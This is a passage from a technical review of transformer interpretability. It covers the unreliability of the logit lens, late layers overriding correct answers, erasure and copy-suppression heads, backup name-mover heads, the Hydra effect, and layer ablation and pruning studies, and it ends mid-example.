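The weak influence of late layers may be partly due to the relative size of their outputs. The residual stream grows with depth, and from about the middle of the model each layer adds less relative to what is already there, so skipping a late layer changes the next layer's input less. Ten problems are also a small sample, but other studies have found the same pattern. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found it in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Siji, Karimi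 Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, found it in most of the seven families of protein models they tested, which predict amino acids instead of words. The main exception was ESM3, whose least influential layers were near the start.

Logit lens measurements suggest that layers past the middle of the model still change which token is ranked first, rather than only adjusting its probability, as the word "refine" can imply. Hu and colleagues looked for the depth at which the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 30%. This happened 95 to 97% of the way through the 32-billion-parameter chat model and 86% of the way through the smallest chat model. Neither harder problems nor training for long written reasoning shifted this point much. They warn that their lens measures are somewhat unstable. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model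 on maths problems, for example, the transition was at layer 23 by the overlap measure but at layer 1 by a measure based on KL divergence.

In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how much computation a model could save by stopping at a middle layer that already gives the final answer. They stopped each model as soon as a layer's output was similar enough to the final output, which they knew in advance, and allowed accuracy to drop by about five percentage points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers, Llama 3 8B 0.2% and Qwen3 8B 0.1%. GPT-OSS-20B could skip the most, at 7.3%.

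Both studies apply the unembedding directly to middle layers, so the answer may appear late partly because this method misses it when it is already present. Either way, the top token that a logit lens shows halfway through a recent model is weak evidence about the output.

Small changes to the logits can replace the top prediction. Wei and colleagues found that in GPT-OSS-20B, the logits as a whole resembled the final ones from early on, but the tokens in the top ten kept changing because slight differences reorder tokens with similar scores. An auditor who reads only the highest-ranked token could mistake a small change in the distribution for a complete reversal.

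### When later layers make a good answer worse

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) report the best-known case of later layers replacing a right answer with a wrong one. They gave models up to 40 labelled example texts, followed by a new text to classify. In the misleading version, they swapped the labels consistently, so every vegetable might be labelled "sport". They used the logit lens to read the answer at each layer, across 11 models and 14 datasets.

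In early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false labels. The two accuracies then diverged sharply at what they call the critical layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy tended to rise with true labels and fall with false ones, an effect they call overthinking. On all but one dataset, stopping GPT-J after layer 16 gave better answers to the misleading prompts than running the whole model.

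To find the cause, Halawi and colleagues zeroed parts of the layers beyond a chosen depth (16 for GPT-J, 30 for GPT2-XL and 32 for GPT-NeoX) and measured accuracy with false labels:

| Model | Full model | Late layers zeroed | Only late attention heads zeroed | Only late MLPs zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

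In GPT-J, removing only the late heads gave nearly all the benefit of stopping early, and with true labels it lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. In GPT-NeoX, no difference exceeds the statistical noise, so the evidence for the role of late heads comes mainly from GPT-J.

They then identified five heads in GPT-J that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new text. Together, these heads favoured the false label over the true one by 6.5 logits on average. Zeroing them closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false labels across the datasets, while zeroing five random heads barely helped. The researchers chose the heads on a toy dataset, which makes the effect on the 14 real datasets more convincing.

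Whether the early answer was better depends on what the user wants. A user who gives forty consistently relabelled examples may want the model to use the new labels, in which case the late heads are helping. The early answer seems to reflect the ordinary meaning of the label words. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a sentiment task, stopping early no longer gave better than random accuracy. In their experiments, later layers override this ordinary association with evidence from the prompt.

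Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, reproduced overthinking on eight classification tasks. They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and versions of both trained further to make their middle layers more readable. They replaced the usual labels with arbitrary words such as "river" and explained the code in the instructions, so the effect does not require labels whose usual meaning fits the class. They also found that early layers often give wrong answers with high confidence, so a high probability in an early readout does not show that the answer has settled. For this reason, they let their 32-layer models stop no earlier than layer 16.

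Overthinking could in principle be another artifact of the logit lens. If the lens favours one label at some layer regardless of the text, accuracy at that layer means little. To correct for this in two-label tasks, Halawi and colleagues counted the right label as the model's answer only when its probability was above that label's median over the dataset. A constant preference for a label raises its probability and its median equally, so the remaining accuracy must come from something that varies with the text.

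Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, used prompts in which all eight examples have the same label, such as "cat", but the new item describes a dog. In Llama 3.2 1B, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on nearly every item at layers 9 to 11 and on none by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

But every item scored was a dog. If the lens is biased towards "dog" at those layers whatever the text, it would score close to 100% even if the model had computed nothing. The comparison run with balanced labels gives some reason to suspect this, because the lens again scored about 100% in the middle layers, yet the final output was right only 49% of the time, which is about chance. Liu replies that both runs use the same lens, so any bias cancels in the comparison. That is true of the difference between the runs, but the claim that the model had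 the right answer rests on the 100% score found in both. Scoring items about cats at the same layers would settle this.

Liu's patching results do not depend on the lens. Copying attention outputs from balanced runs into misleading runs recovered 89% of the lost probability of "dog" when done at five layers of Llama 3.2 1B, and 98% at three layers of Pythia 1B. Attention in a few layers therefore carries much of the effect of the misleading labels, as in GPT-J, whether or not those layers replaced a correct answer.

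### When does an early top token count as a decision?

An early top token is the model's decision only if the layer's contents produce it and the remaining layers carry it through to the output. Checking the first condition requires a comparison across texts, for which Halawi and colleagues used a median. If the lens shows "the" at this layer on most texts, seeing it on one more provides almost no information about that text.

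The second condition needs an experiment, because a lens can show a decision at the wrong layer. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a readout that uses one extra token. In tests on 7-billion-parameter models, the accuracy of answers to science questions rose above chance at layer 14 with this readout, but only around layer 21 with the logit lens. Both readouts were applied to the same model, so the difference in layers comes from the readouts.

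Gupta and colleagues tested, without a lens, how deep in the model the type of answer becomes fixed. They took the residual stream at the last token of a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer into a run on a multiple-choice question with options A to D. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered with a letter, so later layers could determine the required type of answer from the rest of the prompt. When they did it beyond a certain depth, the model answered the multiple-choice question with "positive" or "negative".

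In three of the four models, this switch happened close to the layer at which all the tuned lens's top tokens were valid options. The lens lagged in Llama 3 8B, where near misses such as "neutral" remained among the top tokens after the model had committed to the sentiment task.

The transplant shows when the model has settled on a set of possible answers, which may be well before it picks one. On multiple-choice questions, the top-ranked letter in Pythia 6.9B kept changing through the later layers, with some preference for A in the middle. To find when the model picks its answer, a researcher could transplant the stream between two questions of the same type with different answers, and look for the layer from which the output matches the answer to the question the stream came from.

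The result would still depend on the prompt that receives the transplant, since later attention heads can copy new information from its other tokens. An auditor reading the last token of a misleading prompt at layer 13 of GPT-J might well have found the right label ahead of the false one, even though later heads would then copy the false label from the earlier examples.

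## Later layers that erase what earlier layers wrote

A token that ranks first in a middle layer can lose that rank in two ways. Later layers may add support for another token, as GPT-J's late heads do when they copy a false label from the prompt, or they may erase the first token's support by writing the negative of what earlier layers wrote. A ranked list of tokens can look the same in both cases, so researchers study erasure by tracking what individual components write.

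### Why would a model clear space?

Layers communicate only through the residual stream, a vector of fixed width. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The first 25 layers of a 50-layer model therefore have 100 neurons for every dimension, and the remaining 25 have as many again. An output that no later layer needs would keep taking up room, so they suggest that some components do "memory management" by clearing dimensions that others have filled.

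A head that attends only to the current token multiplies that token's stream by a fixed matrix $M$ and adds the result (ignoring normalisation). If an earlier component wrote a vector $b$, and $Mb = -\lambda b$, then

$$b + Mb = (1-\lambda)\,b.$$

When $\lambda = 1$, none of $b$ remains. A neuron can do something similar by reading along one direction and writing along the opposite one. Elhage and colleagues saw signs of both patterns in the weights of real models, but cautioned that such components might delete information only in some contexts.

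The neuron pattern is common. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, examined two sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia 160M. Almost all of the most frequently active neurons had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions, and most of them were in the first quarter of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues list this as a mystery. Memory management would explain it, though weights alone do not show what a neuron deletes.

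Limited width may not be the reason later layers erase information. *Toy Transformers May Represent Belief State Geometry*, a forum post, describes an attempt to make a small transformer forget information about a coin once that information no longer helped prediction. Narrowing the residual stream was not enough, probably because attention could recompute the information from earlier tokens.

### Following one head's output through GELU-4L

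The most direct demonstration of erasure comes from GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream. In *an adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, a 2023 post that later became a paper, Janiak, Rager, Dao and Lau measured how much of each component's output was still in the stream further up. They defined the projection ratio of a vector $a$ onto a vector $b$ as

$$PR(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}.$$

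Here $b$ is the component's output and $a$ is the stream at a later point. If the stream is $b$ plus anything at right angles to $b$, the ratio is 1. If a later component then adds $-0.9b$, the ratio drops to 0.1. They also used another component's output as $a$. A negative ratio then means that the other component writes partly in the direction opposite to $b$.

Across 300 texts, head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2, with both counts starting at zero) stood out. The median ratio was about 1 after L0H2 wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 together cancelled a median of 90.7% of L0H2's output. They cancelled less than 70% in a quarter of cases and overshot in another quarter, cancelling more than 112%.

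Janiak and colleagues tested whether these heads were responding to L0H2's output or would have written the same vectors regardless. A head has separate weights for choosing which tokens to attend to and for determining what it copies from them. The researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the input to the copying weights in layer 2 and changed nothing else. The ratio after that layer's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on the heads reading L0H2's output through their copying weights.

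A ratio near zero shows that the output is no longer present along its original direction, but as the original post acknowledges, the information may have moved elsewhere in the stream. If later layers rotated $b$ by 90 degrees, the ratio would be 0 even though no information had been lost. Rotation on this scale is plausible. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured how much of each layer's contribution is a fixed transformation of the incoming stream, meaning one that is the same on every text. In a 12-layer model, a fixed linear map accounted for 74% of what a typical layer added, and a pure rotation for 63%. Training a new probe on the stream after layer 2 of GELU-4L would help show whether L0H2's information is gone.

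### How erasure misleads direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is the usual way to compute a component's direct effect from an ordinary forward pass. It counts the component's output in full even when later heads cancel it.

To measure the error, Janiak and colleagues computed the logit difference between the model's top two tokens at every position in 30 training texts. They compared L0H2's contribution to this difference with that of the six erasing heads, counting only the part of those heads' output that came from L0H2. The correlation was −0.702 and the slope was −0.613, so for every logit that L0H2 seemed to add, the six heads removed about 0.6. This cancellation is easy to miss in an ordinary attribution, which counts everything the heads write. In the original post, the correlation computed that way was only −0.159, perhaps because the heads also do unrelated work.

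They then chose four tokens that L0H2's output happens to favour and wrote a prompt for each. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model ranks "bottom" first and "top" second, and direct logit attribution gives L0H2 a high score for favouring "bottom". When they replaced L0H2's input with its input from 300 unrelated texts, this score hardly changed, while the same swap greatly changed the scores of the other high-scoring heads. L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top" on any text, so its score is not evidence that it computed the answer from this prompt.

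The projection ratio is the evidence for erasure. The swap alone does not demonstrate it, because a constant contribution could still survive to the output. Janiak and colleagues selected the prompts to produce a misleading result and studied one head in one very small model, so the experiment does not show how often attribution fails this way. They recommend testing a component on prompts with different correct answers and checking its score by activation patching.

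### A head that suppresses the token being predicted

Erasure can also correct a prediction. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes L10H7, an attention head in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small that lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers already predict. On the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier components copy "love" from the text and predict it again. L10H7 attends back to "love" in the prompt and lowers that token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

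A head determines where to attend by comparing a query, computed from the current token's stream, with a key computed from each token in the text so far. McDougall and colleagues used one token's unembedding vector as the input to L10H7's query, as if the model were predicting only that token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best-matching key belonged to the same token. They then calculated how the head would change the logits if it attended to a single token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, that token's logit was among the ten that fell most.

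These calculations use idealised inputs, so they also tested the explanation on ordinary web text by deleting everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranked as most strongly predicted, and within that output only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They compared the average KL divergence from the model's normal output after this partial deletion, $D_{\text{partial}}$, with the divergence after mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect, $D_{\text{full}}$:

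$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{partial}}}{D_{\text{full}}} = 76.9\%.$$

Copy suppression therefore accounts for about three quarters of the head's direct effect.

The head's direct contribution also spreads probability over more tokens and reduces overconfidence, whereas most other heads do the opposite. McDougall and colleagues do not know why such heads form. The heads may reduce overconfidence in general, or correct early heads that copy too readily. They may also offset a side effect of using one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, but that cannot explain the weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia, which has separate matrices.

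Copy suppression differs from clearing space because it targets a prediction rather than one component's output. Any combination of earlier components that raises the prediction of "love" can trigger it. Removing those components leaves the head with nothing to suppress, so copy suppression is one cause of self-repair.

### Suppression neurons in the last layers

MLPs contain similar parts. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix to see which logits the neuron raises or lowers. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a related set of tokens, such as years, and have little effect on most others. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set, such as all tokens containing an opening parenthesis. In five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random seeds, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle layers, but suppression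 neurons abruptly outnumbered them at the very end. Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons are far more active when the next token belongs to the set they suppress than when it doesn't. They suggest that these neurons respond when, for example, a year is plausible but not certain, and that their output combines with that of prediction neurons to give a better-calibrated estimate. A token whose score falls in late layers may therefore still be the most likely answer.

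*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that the final layers had the highest density of suppression neurons in every model it covers. It suggests that these neurons may also delete old features and suppress invalid tokens. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) covers newer models that run a block of layers several times. In most of them, prediction and suppression neurons tend to be in the closing block, which runs once. All these counts come from weights, so they show which tokens a neuron can suppress but not how much it suppresses them on a given text.

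Whole layers can also work against a prediction. McGrath and colleagues found MLP layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that reduce the score of the top token. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), heads in the last six layers of Qwen and SmolLM3 models write the label implied by the prompt's examples, and the final MLPs shift the prediction back towards the label seen most often. A lens applied between those heads and the final MLPs would exaggerate the lead of the label implied by the examples.

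Some erasure happens much earlier. The residual stream at each position starts as the input token's embedding, which the model has to replace with a prediction of the next token. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) finds that over 80% of the neurons that fire on particular tokens suppress the token that triggered them. So when the input token disappears from an early readout, the model may be actively removing it as well as adding other information.

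### How much of the logit cancels?

Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* contains the broadest measurement, on 18 models of up to 7 billion parameters. It splits the predicted token's logit into contributions from single neurons and single attention channels (a head in the main model has 64 channels). The median ratio of the total size of the negative contributions to the net contribution (positive minus negative) was 7.

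Oskin describes this as seven times more mass pushing away from the token than carrying it, where "carrying" refers to the net $N$, which is support $P$ minus opposition $Q$. If $Q = 7N$, then $P = 8N$, so for every 8 logits in favour of the token there are 7 against. Opposition does not outweigh support seven to one, since the token would then have a very negative score.

This is a great deal of cancellation, but most of it may not be erasure in the sense of a later component reading and removing an earlier signal. The sum ignores the order in which components write. To find out whether any of the opposition is aimed at particular tokens, Oskin collected pairs of positions that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. At each position, Oskin computed $Q/P$ for the token that had won at the other position and lost here, for another token in the model's top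 fifty, and for a random token:

| Model | Losing token | Other top-fifty token | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's 12-layer model | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| GPT-2 124M | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The losing token met no more opposition than a token that was never close to winning. Its net score was nearly always positive, and it lost because the winner's was higher. The opposition was spread over thousands of components, about as evenly as if the signs had been assigned at random. Oskin concludes that this opposition is a by-product of moving information between layers and keeping the residual stream organised.

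McDougall and colleagues did find a head that suppresses particular tokens, L10H7, in a model the same size as GPT-2 124M. This is compatible with Oskin's result, because copy suppression requires a predicted token that already appears in the text, and Oskin did not select for such cases. Half of L10H7's benefit to the model comes from 5% of predictions, so a median over pairs could miss it. Counting by channel would also split the head's effect into 64 parts. Targeted erasure exists, but the seven-to-one figure does not measure how common it is.

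This erasure does not seem confined to small models. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters contain neurons that oppose an earlier signal during normal operation.

### What an auditor sees before the erasure

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies the logit lens to a 28-layer model that has been told not to use a certain word. The lens gives the forbidden word almost no probability until layer 22, after which the probability rises whether or not the model is about to obey. It keeps rising when the model disobeys, but peaks around layer 25 and then falls when the model obeys. An auditor who read only the layers before the peak could easily conclude that the model was going to disobey.

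The falling probability doesn't prove that a component cancelled the word's support, since a rise in another word's logit would lower it too. Reading the residual stream twice in each layer, before the attention heads and again before the MLP, can narrow down the cause, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* does for letter counting. If the word's own logit drops between the two readings, the heads caused the drop, apart from any effect of normalisation.

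The risk of erasure depends on depth. Oskin added vectors to a 12-layer model and measured how much of each vector's direction remained at the output. A vector added before the second layer kept about 10%, and one added in the last third kept up to 80%. Later layers may have rotated or cancelled the vectors, but in both cases a logit lens applied to an early layer gives a poor estimate of what will reach the output.

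### Erased information may already have been used

Janiak and colleagues define clean-up as removing information after other components have read it. Under that definition, an auditor would be wrong to dismiss a word just because it is gone by the last layer.

Suppose component A writes 2 logits for "Mars", a later component C reads this and writes 3 logits for "red", and a third component, E, then cancels "Mars". The final stream supports only "red", and A's direct effect on "red" is zero. Yet if a researcher removes A at the start, "red" loses all 3 logits, because C has nothing to read. If the researcher instead deletes "Mars" from the stream after C has run, the logits for "red" don't change. The "Mars" information can therefore look essential or useless, depending on where the researcher intervenes.

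Oskin found dependence of this kind by tracing which earlier components supply the input to a later one. Removing those components cut the later component's activation by two thirds, while removing the same number of random earlier components left it unchanged. Direct logit attribution does not measure this indirect effect. The GELU-4L experiments don't show whether layer 1 depends on L0H2, because they track the head's output until it is removed but don't test what layer 1 does with it. The head seems to carry information about a token's position in the text, which could well be useful to layer 1.

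Copy suppression complicates the reply because the component that uses the information also erases it. When a lens ranks "love" first just before L10H7, the model then uses that prediction to make "love" less likely. An auditor who showed that later layers respond to "love" would still need to check whether the response raises or lowers the word's score.

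## What happens when a layer or attention head is removed

L10H7, the head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the score of "love" after "All's fair in love and", is also part of the best-known example of backup. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. When they removed the three attention heads that contributed most to this answer, the model still gave it, by almost as large a margin.

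### Name mover heads and their backups

Wang and colleagues defined the margin as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. Across 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

To find the heads with the largest direct effect on the margin, Wang and colleagues replaced what each head sent to the output with what it sent on a matching sentence about three unrelated people. L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 stood out. They call these name mover heads because the heads attend strongly to the right name and copy whatever name they attend to. Heads in earlier layers detect that "John" appears twice and steer the name movers away from it. L10H7 and one other head work against the name movers by lowering the score of the name they attend to.

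The researchers then ablated all three name movers at once by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This keeps the grammatical information but removes any sign of which name is right. The margin fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search in the ablated model, other heads now had large direct effects. They picked the top eight and called them backup name mover heads.

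Only four of the backups behave much like name movers in the undamaged model. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the remaining two mostly copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

Backups also make it hard to tell whether an explanation is complete. Wang and colleagues explain the task by a circuit, a set of components that together do most of the work, and theirs has 26 heads. A smaller circuit without the backups matched the intact model about as well as the full one did. The omission showed up only when they removed the same heads, $K$, from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, and compared the average margins $F$:

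$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

If $K$ is the three name movers, the model keeps most of its margin, but the smaller circuit does not. Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest version of this test, in which a search for the worst choice of $K$ found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original margin. The model therefore contains ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

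### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero so that a model learns not to depend on any single part. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without any form of dropout. Compensation therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues call this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows its heads.

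They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model completes with "baseball". On each prompt, they first ran the model normally and recorded the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer on the top token's logit. They then resample-ablated one layer at the last token and recorded the direct effects again, averaging over 15 substitute prompts.

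If a later layer $k$ contributes $d_k$ logits in the normal run and $d'_k$ after the ablation, the compensation is the sum of the changes:

$$C = \sum_{k\ \text{later}} (d'_k - d_k).$$

With the final normalisation held fixed, the total effect of the ablated layer is its direct effect minus $C$.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 substantially raised the contribution of attention layer 20, while the contributions of the other later attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLP layers that had been lowering the top token's logit lowered it less after the ablation. As in the constructed example from the first section, layer 20 acted as a backup, and these MLP layers acted as erasers that had less to erase with layer 18 removed.

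Together, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. For each layer, McGrath and colleagues fitted a straight line predicting the compensation on a prompt from the ablated layer's direct effect. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the line explained 92% of the variance. The line's slope shows how complete the compensation was, and would be 1 if later layers made up for the whole loss. Past layer 13 the slope was always below 1, so ablating those layers still reduced the logit, though by much less than the direct effect.

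Earlier layers fitted the line poorly. Removing one had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because its output reaches the answer mainly through later layers. Removing one of the last few layers had a direct effect, but there were almost no later layers to respond to the change.

The source of the compensation also changed with depth. After early layers were ablated, later attention layers contributed considerably. By layer 22, the MLPs' response predicted the compensation much better than the attention layers' response did. At layer 23, where the "Hydra effect" was most regular, almost all of the response came from MLPs erasing less, rather than from other attention heads.

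When attention layer 18 is removed, attention layer 20 compensates, and the support that a logit lens shows after layer 18 survives in the normal run. At layer 23, a logit lens would overstate the support that reaches the output, because later MLPs cancel part of it even when nothing is removed. An average of 70% restored does not distinguish between these two cases.

The experiment ablates whole attention layers, so it does not identify which heads in layer 20 respond. McGrath and colleagues also could not tell whether layer 20 replaces only the missing logits or also other information from layer 18 that later layers would have used.

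### Searching for backups by ablating twice

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by looking for changes in the score of a known answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that does not need the answer. A researcher chooses a set of components to remove, $S$, then ablates each head outside $S$ in both the intact model and the model without $S$, looking for heads whose removal has a larger effect when $S$ is missing.

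Let $\delta_u$ be the logit changes from removing head $u$ from the intact model, and $\delta_{u|S}$ the changes from removing it when $S$ is already gone. The score is

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. It is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its normal probability, averaged over many texts. A change that raises every logit equally has size zero, since it leaves all the probabilities as they were.

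The second ablation distinguishes the erasure and backup cases of the constructed example, which removing A alone could not do. In the backup case, B writes nothing while A is present, so removing B from the intact model has no effect. Once A is gone, removing B lowers the logit by 1.4, and B's score is positive. In the erasure case, removing B from the intact model raises the logit by 1.4, and removing it after A changes nothing, so B's score is negative. Ranking by this score puts backups at the top and would miss the erasing MLPs of Chinchilla 7B.

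Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name mover circuit, with the three name movers as $S$ and the other 141 heads as candidates. The method ranked a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time. Measuring each head's effect after the removal, without subtracting its effect before, did so 76% of the time.

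To test whether the method just picks up heads that respond to any damage, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal hurts the model about as much as removing the name movers. When they used the 16 best matches as $S$, the method ranked the backups slightly worse than chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model. It compares ablations with disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the removed block computed, and finds that compensation depends on the block's content.

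On Gong and colleagues' prompts, removing the name movers lowered the margin by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. The backups were already contributing to the answer before the removal, so the usual word for them, "dormant", is too strong. Ahmad and colleagues question whether such heads switch on at all. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach in this circuit, seven oppose an earlier signal in proportion to its strength, even without an ablation.

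A head's contribution can rise without the answer depending on the rise, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their normal outputs. This caused a further loss of 0.57 logits. The backups' contribution had risen by 1.11 logits, about twice that loss, so something else must have made up the rest. The suppressing heads are a likely candidate, because they have less to suppress when other heads write less of the right name.

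They also added each method's top eight heads to a circuit that contained the name movers but not the backups. They measured incompleteness as the difference between the margin the circuit loses and the margin the whole model loses when the name movers are removed. The table compares these results with how much performance drops when the same heads are held at their normal outputs.

| Heads added to the circuit | Incompleteness (logits) | Margin lost when held at normal outputs |
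|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | – |
| Documented backups | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Top eight by effect after removal only | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Eight random heads | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Conditional co-ablation cut the incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, and the heads it found accounted for more of the compensation than the documented backups did. Some of these heads are therefore probably backups that Wang and colleagues left off their list. But the heads that gave the lowest incompleteness accounted for almost none of the compensation. A circuit can evidently match the model's total loss without the heads that do most of the compensating, so the drop in incompleteness would be weak evidence without the compensation figures in the last column.

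Results beyond this circuit are positive but weaker. In 12 tests on four kinds of heads, Gong and colleagues compared the scores with how much the margin fell when they held heads at their normal outputs. The two rankings agreed better than chance in 11 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. They also used the method on eight other models from six families to complete circuits of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. The chosen heads always did better than random ones, and in five of the eight models they also did better than the model's next most typical induction heads, which is a tougher comparison.

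The method is fast enough for routine use. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU. The researcher must first specify which components to remove, and the method finds backups only for those.

### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Removing a whole layer often has little effect. Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other barely raised perplexity. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleting one layer or swapping two neighbours generally left 72 to 95% of the top predictions unchanged across eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. Middle layers were the most robust. Swapping did less harm than deleting, which suggests that some neighbouring layers can work in either order. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that layers in the second half of a model depend little on one another.

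Removing the first layer severely damaged performance in every model. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* explains this by treating that layer as an extension of the embedding. Without it, the later layers receive input unlike anything they received in training. The damage from removing it is therefore only weak evidence about where the model works out a particular answer.

Agreement on the next token of ordinary text is also an easy test, since much of that text is predictable. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and had them write full answers. Removing certain layers sharply lowered scores on maths word problems and programming tasks but left summaries of news articles about as good as before.

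Removing layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B substantially lowered its accuracy on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, even when Shrestha and colleagues asked for only the first token of the answer. The model had therefore lost some of its ability to do arithmetic, and the drop was not only due to small errors growing over a long answer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing layer 23 led to many more programs with unbalanced parentheses. These layers would have seemed redundant if they had been tested only on summaries.

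Removing a layer can even improve performance. *TELL-TALE* (2025) reports that a Llama model did better on a set of hard maths problems without layer 3, whereas removing early layers brought accuracy on commonsense questions close to zero. A layer that helps on some tasks and hurts on others could have an average effect near zero.

Research on pruning, which removes layers to make models faster, gives further reason to doubt that a layer has a fixed importance. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of which layers to remove depended much more on the calibration setup used to score them than on the search algorithm. The best choice also depends on whether anything replaces the removed layers. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated about 53,000 pruned models, covering every combination of layer groups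 in models from four families. Without a replacement, the best groups to remove were spread out. When a simple linear map replaced the missing layers, the best choice became a single continuous block, because the map made up for the interaction between neighbouring layers.

Su and colleagues add that repair from outside the model. An ordinary model may keep its answer after a deletion simply because the answer had a large lead, so robustness alone does not show that later layers repair anything. For example, if a token leads by 5 logits and a layer contributes 2 of them, the token stays on top after the layer is removed, even if no other component responds.

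### Recovered accuracy in tabular models

Self-repair and redundancy are easy to confuse, as a study of tabular foundation models shows. These models take a table with labelled and unlabelled rows, such as patients with and without a known diagnosis, and fill in the missing labels without further training. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) skipped one layer at a time in six such models. Either explanation could account for good accuracy at the final layer. To distinguish the two, they trained a separate decoder for each layer, much like a tuned lens, and measured accuracy at every layer after the skipped one.

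In the middle and later layers, accuracy often dropped just after the skipped layer and then recovered. Rezaei Balef and colleagues take this pattern as evidence of self-repair, but accuracy can recover even if no later layer changes what it does.

Suppose three layers, A, C and D, each normally add 1 to the correct label's lead over the wrong one, and the model is right whenever this lead is positive. The table shows the lead at three depths, with A present and with A skipped.

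| | At A's position | After C | After D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing skipped | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A skipped, later layers unchanged | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A skipped, C adds 2 instead of 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

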